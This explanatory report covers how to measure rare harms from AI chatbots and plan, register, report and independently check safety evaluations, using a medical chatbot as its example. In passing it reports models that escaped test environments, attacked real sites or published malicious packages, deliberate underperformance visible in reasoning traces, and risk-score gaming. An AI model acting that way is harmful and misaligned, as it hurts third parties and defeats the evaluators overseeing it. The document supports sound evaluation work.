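The effective sample size is the number of tests divided by the design effect. Suppose the company's 500 messages consist of 50 situations, each in ten wordings. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the 500 messages carry about as much information as 263 independent ones. That number falls to 91 with a correlation of 0.5, and to 50 if the chatbot always gives the same result for all ten wordings of a situation.

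If no harm appeared in any of the 500 tests, the harm rate would seem to be at most 0.6%, but with 263 independent messages the limit is about 1.1%. This correction is rough, so for the final figure Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between groups.

Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem, as repeated runs did in the cheating test with 25 scenarios. *evalci* (2026), which describes a free program for analysing test results, reports that standard errors (the typical size of errors due to chance) can more than triple once the calculation allows for this. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so a standard error three times as large means that the test was effectively a ninth of its apparent size. The program uses methods that Miller set out for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

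Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that four prompts had produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per prompt is therefore 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per answer is more relevant to users, but Anthropic did not report how many answers were harmful. That rate could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful answer, to 1.2%, if each produced five.

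### Reaching rarer failures

Simple random testing requires a very large number of tests when harms are rare. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, takes about 10 million tests. The same limit applies to OpenAI's replays of old conversations. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch a new kind of misbehaviour if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 sampled items, they could be confident of catching only behaviour with a rate of at least 0.003%. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

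The company could oversample its Spanish conversations and weight the results, which statisticians call stratified sampling. It could do the same with conversations about urgent symptoms. If these make up 2% of conversations and the chatbot fails in 5% of them, they account for the whole harm rate of 0.1%, and the company can test only urgent conversations. It then needs 59 of them, instead of 2,995 random ones, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. To detect a halving of the harm rate, it needs about 710 per version instead of 37,000. This is by far the cheapest way to improve the testing, but the company has to know the 2% figure accurately and be sure that the other conversations are harmless.

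Importance sampling takes the same idea further. The tester draws cases from a distribution *q(x)* in which failures are common, then multiplies each result by *p(x)* / *q(x)*, the ratio of the case's real frequency to its frequency in the test. If a kind of message makes up one in 10,000 real conversations and one in ten test messages, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The tester has to find a good *q(x)*. Kim and colleagues used school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be changed, and found that the models' errors were concentrated in a few versions. In a problem about a juggler, 82% of one model's errors came from versions in which two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. Their program ran a batch of problems, chose more of the versions that had caused errors, and repeated the process. In the best case, this cut the number of model runs needed for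 the same precision by a factor of 156. The researchers left out combinations of model and problem with too few errors to study, so the method is less well tested where failures are rarest. Medical conversations also have no clear list of parts to vary.

Another approach changes the model instead of the prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered models' internal activity to make them more willing to answer harmful requests. They sampled answers from each altered model and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling to produce matching results, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000.

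Repeating requests had a large effect in their brute-force tests, as it had with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% when asked 10,000 times. Innocent changes of wording also mattered. Paraphrasing one request about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

Importance sampling can fail without any obvious sign. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes what happens when the substitute model rarely produces some of the original's possible failures. Suppose half of the original's harmful answers are of a kind that the substitute gives only once in a million times. A thousand samples will almost certainly miss them, and the estimate will be about half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error. If one does appear, its enormous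 weight will make the estimate far too high. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. Their method periodically shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to become harmful.

Angell's method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders seldom have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and answers. It estimates the probability of a rare event in steps. If one prompt in ten produces a very long answer, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is one in 100. With more steps, the method can estimate the probability of much rarer events, sometimes with as few as 200 tests. It worked on GPT-5.4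 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the behaviour tested was excessive length, which is easy to grade on a continuous scale. The prompts were also artificial strings of text, so the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for predicting failures that have not yet happened. For each test prompt, the method measures how often the model would respond with the harmful behaviour if asked repeatedly. A prompt with a probability of one in 10,000 will look safe in an ordinary test, but it is 100 times as likely to produce the behaviour as a prompt with a probability of one in a million.

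The forecast then works as follows:

1. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with the risk.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores.
3. Plot each score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

On this scale, a straight line means that −ln *p* shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third each time, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

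Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the errors must have been very large.

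Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. A smaller test sampled answers and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key word, and this gave much smaller errors. The method also assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but attackers have an incentive to look for different ones.

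Later work has addressed some of these weaknesses. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of a fixed sentence, and successfully predicted the worst case among new prompts. The test was fairly easy, because they randomly divided 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so most requests appeared in both sets, and the set of new prompts was little more than twice the size of the set used for the forecast. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the forecast as best suited to anticipating when failures will appear at scale, and offers a more precise method for measuring one particular rare event.

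Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, report a more serious problem. They used real prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

They trace the error to three causes. The highest scores in a small sample vary by chance, the true relationship may curve away from the straight line, and the sample may lack a rare kind of prompt that appears after release. Fitting the line more carefully cannot correct for the missing prompts. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a sample of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

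Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its risks follow the line more closely. In two artificial settings, a game about a secret password and a maze with traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and also lowered the worst risk. They have tried it only on language models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Training a model on its risk score could also teach it to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in the answer. When they checked longer answers, the original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 and the trained model in none.

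## Planning, reporting and independently checking an assessment

The health company now knows roughly how many conversations each kind of test requires. It still has to decide what order to run the tests in, because each one depends on the results of the last. The nurses can't define delayed care well until the red team has shown them what it looks like, and the engineers can't score a fixed test without a definition. Before it sees any results, the company also has to decide which ones would stop a release.

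### A plan on one page

Suppose the company is about to replace its chatbot with a new version. It wants to be reasonably sure that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 will contain advice that would delay urgent care. Its plan could look like this:

| Step | Sample | Continue if | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red teaming | Four emergency doctors, four triage nurses, four Spanish-speaking patients | Engineers have repaired every failure that recurs | Two days bring no new kind of failure, or after ten days |
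| 2. Definition and scoring | 300 conversations, 100 of them harmful, with two nurses reading each | Kappa is at least 0.7, and the automated judge flags at least 90 of the 100 | Three revisions have failed (doctors then rewrite the definition) |
| 3. Fixed tests | 500 urgent messages and 200 about minor complaints | At most 15 urgent messages fail, and at most 10 minor ones lead to hospital | Each version has had one run |
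| 4. Trial with users | 2,000 random account holders, half using the chatbot and half their usual sources | The chatbot group makes fewer wrong decisions, and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero difference | All 2,000 have finished |
| 5. Staged release | A random 2% of accounts for a week, with about 400 urgent conversations | At most 12 of the 400 are harmful, and at most 6 of those are in Spanish | The 13th harmful conversation, or the 7th in Spanish |
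| 6. Monitoring | Each month, 1,000 flagged conversations and 2,000 unflagged ones that mention a symptom | The estimated harm rate stays below 0.1% | The rate passes 0.1% (the old version then returns) |

Most of these limits are matters of judgement, and another company could defend different ones. The limit of 12 in the staged release was calculated earlier for 20,000 conversations, about the number that 2% of accounts have in a week. A version with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce about 20 harmful conversations and would rarely pass. At six minutes each, nurses could read the 400 conversations in 40 hours, plus the time needed to select them.

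Spanish has a separate limit because the overall limit could let a bad version through. At present 60% of the harmful conversations are in Spanish, which would be 12 of the 20. A version that fixed every failure in other languages but none in Spanish would produce about 12 harmful conversations and meet the overall limit more than half the time. It would fail the Spanish limit about 95% of the time. However, with both limits in place, a version that halved the harm in every language would fail about 40% of the time. The company could reduce that figure by enrolling more Spanish speakers and recalculating the limits.

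A staged release exposes real patients to an unproven version, so the nurses should read the urgent conversations as they arrive. If the new version gave harmful advice in half of them, the nurses would find the 13th harmful conversation after reading about 26, probably on the first day. If the company had released the version to everybody and looked at the results a week later, there would have been 10,000 harmful conversations.

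When monitoring turns up a new kind of failure, the red team can look for variations on it, and the engineers can add the resulting messages to the fixed tests, but they should keep them in a separate set. Mixing them into the original 500 would give the next version a harder test than the last one had, so it might look worse even if it had improved. Gradual decline is harder to notice than a new fault, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* lists it among the main obstacles to monitoring, along with logs scattered across different parts of a system.

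### Registering the plan

A company that can change its plan after seeing the results can usually get a favourable result. Suppose 5% of urgent conversations are harmful. If the company tests a sample of 59 urgent conversations, it has about a 5% chance of finding no harm. If it tests ten separate samples of that size, it has a 39% chance of finding no harm in at least one, and it could publish that result without mentioning the others.

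Registering a plan means depositing a dated copy where the company can't alter it. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose this for AI evaluations. They point out that commercial developers have a strong incentive to report only the benchmarks on which their systems do well, or to choose the most flattering analysis. Drug companies had a similar incentive, and evidence of side effects often stayed hidden. Most jurisdictions now require companies to register the methods of clinical trials in advance, and registration tends to reduce false positives.

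*PREP-Eval v1.0*, a summary of the protocol, divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. The team registers its plan at the end of the third phase, before it collects the main data. In the last phase it publishes a final report that explains every departure from the plan. For example, if a pilot shows that the nurses can't apply the definition, the company can rewrite it, but readers will be able to see that it did so and why.

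Kaur wants developers to register the categories of harm, the harm rates they aim to detect, how they will draw the sample and the criteria for their decision. The health company could register its one-page plan, the nurses' rubric and the method of analysis. It can keep the test messages secret and register only their number and origin.

Exploratory red teaming is harder to register in advance, because nobody can list the failures that testers will discover. The company can still register who will take part, for how long and when they will stop. A registered plan can still be a bad one, and a dishonest company could run its tests privately and then register a plan it knew would succeed. That would be much harder if an outside body drew the sample.

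### Two guides from NIST

In September 2026 NIST published its *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an evaluation modelled on its ARIA pilot. Evaluators choose a scenario and write a "test packet", which defines the limits an application must stay within. They then combine model testing, red teaming and field testing. The pilot used "measurement trees" to bring together annotators' judgements and testers' own impressions, and NIST (2025) presents these trees as a transparent way to summarise results. A single score can still hide a great deal. In the pilot, for example, the television application's risk score rose because testers gave it lukewarm ratings.

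The other guide is NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released in August 2026 with comments open until 6 October. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification, and validation". The draft describes how an organisation can build its own assessment from Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks related to the concepts it wants to measure. For the health company, the Events might include the red-team exercise and the staged release, the Tools might include the nurses' rubric, and one Block might concern delayed care.

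Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages of NIST's draft framework as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. It also warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people treat it as a target. Marks, a risk consultant, approves of the draft's flexibility because he has seen organisations become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk.

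The ARIA manual is more useful to a company that wants a ready-made design, and TEVV-Athlon is more useful to one whose product doesn't suit that design. But a company that designs its own assessment can make it too easy. PREP-Eval addresses this problem by recommending that the plan be registered before the results are known, so that outsiders can see how demanding the assessment was. The health company could choose its objectives with TEVV-Athlon, borrow ARIA's combination of tests and register the plan as PREP-Eval recommends.

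### What a report has to contain

Developers publish a lot about their tests but often leave out the basic numbers. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine documents reported how strongly the results depended on one another, so readers couldn't tell whether 500 answers were as informative as 500 independent tests or only 50.

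Some developers also leave out how they chose their tests. Carro and colleagues looked at recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, from some of the largest companies. They found very little about why the developers had chosen particular benchmarks or whether they had run others without reporting them. When developers did justify a benchmark, they usually cited its popularity.

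Kaur proposes a 22-field template that a developer would complete for each model and each category of harm when its tests find no failures. The fields include the unit of testing, the exact counts, the number of answers per prompt, the upper limit on the harm rate, how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe, and the claim that the result supports. If a harm occurs about once in 10,000 tries and a system passes all 520 AdvBench prompts, Kaur thinks the developer should publish the upper limit of one in 174 instead of saying that it observed no harmful outputs.

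According to Kaur, filling in the template is mostly a matter of reporting what developers already know. This is true of the counts, but measuring how often testers succeed against a known unsafe model takes an experiment. The template also has no fields for how the developer recruited testers or how accurate the judge was, and the health company needs to report both. Its entry for the staged release might read:

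| Item | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version, instructions, filters and app, with the dates of the test |
| Recruitment | A random 2% of accounts |
| Instructions | None for users; the nurses' rubric is attached |
| Unit | Conversations, about 20,000 in all |
| Count | 9 harmful, from 9 different users; 5 in Spanish |
| Accuracy | The filter for urgent symptoms found 96 of 100 known cases; the nurses caught 47 of 50 known harmful conversations |
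| Uncertainty | 0.045%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02% to 0.085% |
| Claim | During that week, fewer than one conversation in 1,000 contained advice that would delay urgent care |

Readers can use the accuracy figures to check the claim. If the filter and the nurses together missed about 10% of harmful conversations, the upper limit rises from 0.085% to roughly 0.095%, which is still below 0.1%. If the nurses had caught only 40 of the 50 known cases, the limit would have risen to 0.11%, and the company could not have made the claim. Even with good scoring, the claim doesn't cover what the patients did after the conversations, or a later month in which they report different symptoms.

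OpenAI likewise recommends that reports state which claim a test was designed to examine and give the evidence that the result is valid. It distinguishes claims about what a model can do, how well safeguards resist attack, and how models compare. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft of AI 800-2 similarly advises evaluators to begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results.

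### Who pays, who chooses and who gets access

The company's staff would write this report, and their employer wants to release the new version. Kaur considers outside evaluation the only answer to that conflict of interest, because better statistics can't remove it. Outsiders could run their own tests and check whether the company's test was large enough and close enough to real use to support the company's claim.

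But outside evaluators depend on the companies too. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, said in one report that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gave it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. According to NPR, METR takes no other payment from them, but some of the people on the project had close personal relationships with company staff. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote its products, and the two companies didn't address the possible conflict of interest in their press releases.

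Finding people with no such ties is difficult. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, founder of a British consultancy that checks the safety of systems, told NPR that the careers of people with the right expertise have usually crossed. Excluding everyone with a connection would therefore be unrealistic. Publishing the connections helps readers, and so does involving universities and government agencies, as Anka Reuel of Stanford suggested.

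The developer usually decides how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, states that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed all of this. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

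Evaluators may also be unable to use the time they get. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. OpenAI has given several organisations much deeper access by letting them read a model's reasoning traces, the text it produces while working towards an answer. These traces can reveal deliberate underperformance that is not visible in the answer.

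Developers hesitate to grant evaluators deep access because it could expose their systems to theft. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need protection too, and warns that without it, outsiders may be unable to trust an evaluation's independence or results. For instance, a developer that can see the test questions could train its next model on them.

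The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that its member companies may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. This lets the developer decide when outsiders assess its system and how thoroughly. The health company could give up some of that control by paying a university hospital a fixed fee in advance, letting the hospital's statisticians draw the sample of conversations and write some of the test messages, and giving them the right to publish whatever they find.

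### When the test itself is faulty

In 2026 several companies discovered that their safety tests had not run under the conditions they thought. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from test environments that outside firms supplied. In one, a model solved an exercise by publishing a malicious software package in a public registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

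OpenAI disclosed a similar case from a test with the evaluation firm Irregular. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did. An imaginary target happened to have the same name as a real website, which the model attacked. According to a commentary in SC Media, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same fault in one scenario. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was different because OpenAI's models escaped from the company's own test environment through a previously unknown weakness.

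These faults also reduce the value of the results. A model with internet access might look up the solution to an exercise, and its score would then not measure what it can do alone. If several developers hire the same evaluator, one fault can distort all their results, even though the reports look like independent evidence.

The SC Media commentary recommends that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, its network settings and the model's safeguards. Contracts should require evaluators to tell a customer about a serious fault in any environment used for that customer's tests, even if somebody else's test revealed it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. On a smaller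 scale, if the health company's chatbot can book appointments, somebody has to make sure that 500 test messages don't fill up a real clinic's appointment slots.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act is the most explicit about testing. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which, according to Carro and colleagues, requires state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to the risk. A measured harm rate or a trial with people could meet that requirement, but neither is mandatory. NPR reports that the Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them.

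Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments with four layers: internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The companies have agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both meet their commitments with assessments that can't be compared.

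The main state laws work mostly through disclosure:

| State | What large developers must do | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Not compulsory |
| New York | Disclose safety practices and report incidents | Not compulsory |
| Illinois | The same, with the results of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Every year from 2028 |

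Illinois modelled much of its law on the other two, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit as the most significant difference. The law prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit, which might leave out the counts an outsider needs.

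Two California laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 will require AI auditors to register with the state and bar them from checking their own earlier work. Their reports must include results and supporting documents. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the laws don't require any company to commission an audit, although having one may reduce its legal liability. A separate California law does require operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

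Neither the accord nor any of these accounts of the state laws mentions a required harm rate or a representative sample of users. Much therefore depends on the frameworks that companies write for themselves. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

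California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but a vague framework is hard to violate. The scores are based on what companies had written, and some companies may do more than they promise. Even so, if a framework contains no numbers, an auditor checking compliance with it has no harm rate to check. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that the new federal task force is considering how officials could verify companies' safety claims for themselves.

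The health company isn't a large frontier developer, so the state laws on frontier models don't apply to it. It has to decide for itself whether to measure how often its chatbot delays urgent care.

### Is there time for all this?

Many developers would object that an assessment like this takes too long. They replace their models every few months, so a careful estimate may describe a version that nobody uses any more. Such an assessment can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation firm EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity test built on unpublished software weaknesses. Information about one such weakness can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

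For the health company, the objection is weaker than it looks, because most of the work carries over to the next version, including the definition, the rubric, the nurses' training and the fixed tests. A routine update needs only another run of the fixed tests and a week of staged release, with about 40 hours of reading. The company can reserve the full red-team exercise and the trial of 2,000 people for larger changes. It has to be careful about what counts as routine, since a small change in the chatbot's instructions, or an update to a model rented from another firm, could alter the chatbot's advice in ways the engineers didn't intend.

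Better reporting takes very little time. A developer that has counted four harmful answers can publish that count and the number of tests. Planning may also save money. Carro and colleagues argue that a written plan helps a team anticipate problems before paying for expensive data.

The objection is stronger when the concern is a rare catastrophe. No evaluator can complete a large uplift trial in four days, and simply repeating tests may never provide enough of them. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research argues that outsiders should test models during training instead of just before release, partly because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before release. Starting earlier would also give evaluators more time, but the model would keep changing while they worked, so they would have to repeat some tests on the final version.

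The shortage of time is partly the developers' own choice. The 20 days in the AEF-1 standard are three working weeks more than the five that SecureBio agreed to, which is not a long delay even for a model that will be replaced in a few months. A company that waited alone might lose customers to a faster rival. This risk is a good argument for Kokotajlo's proposal to require outside evaluations by law and specify how extensive they must be, since every developer would then face the same delay.
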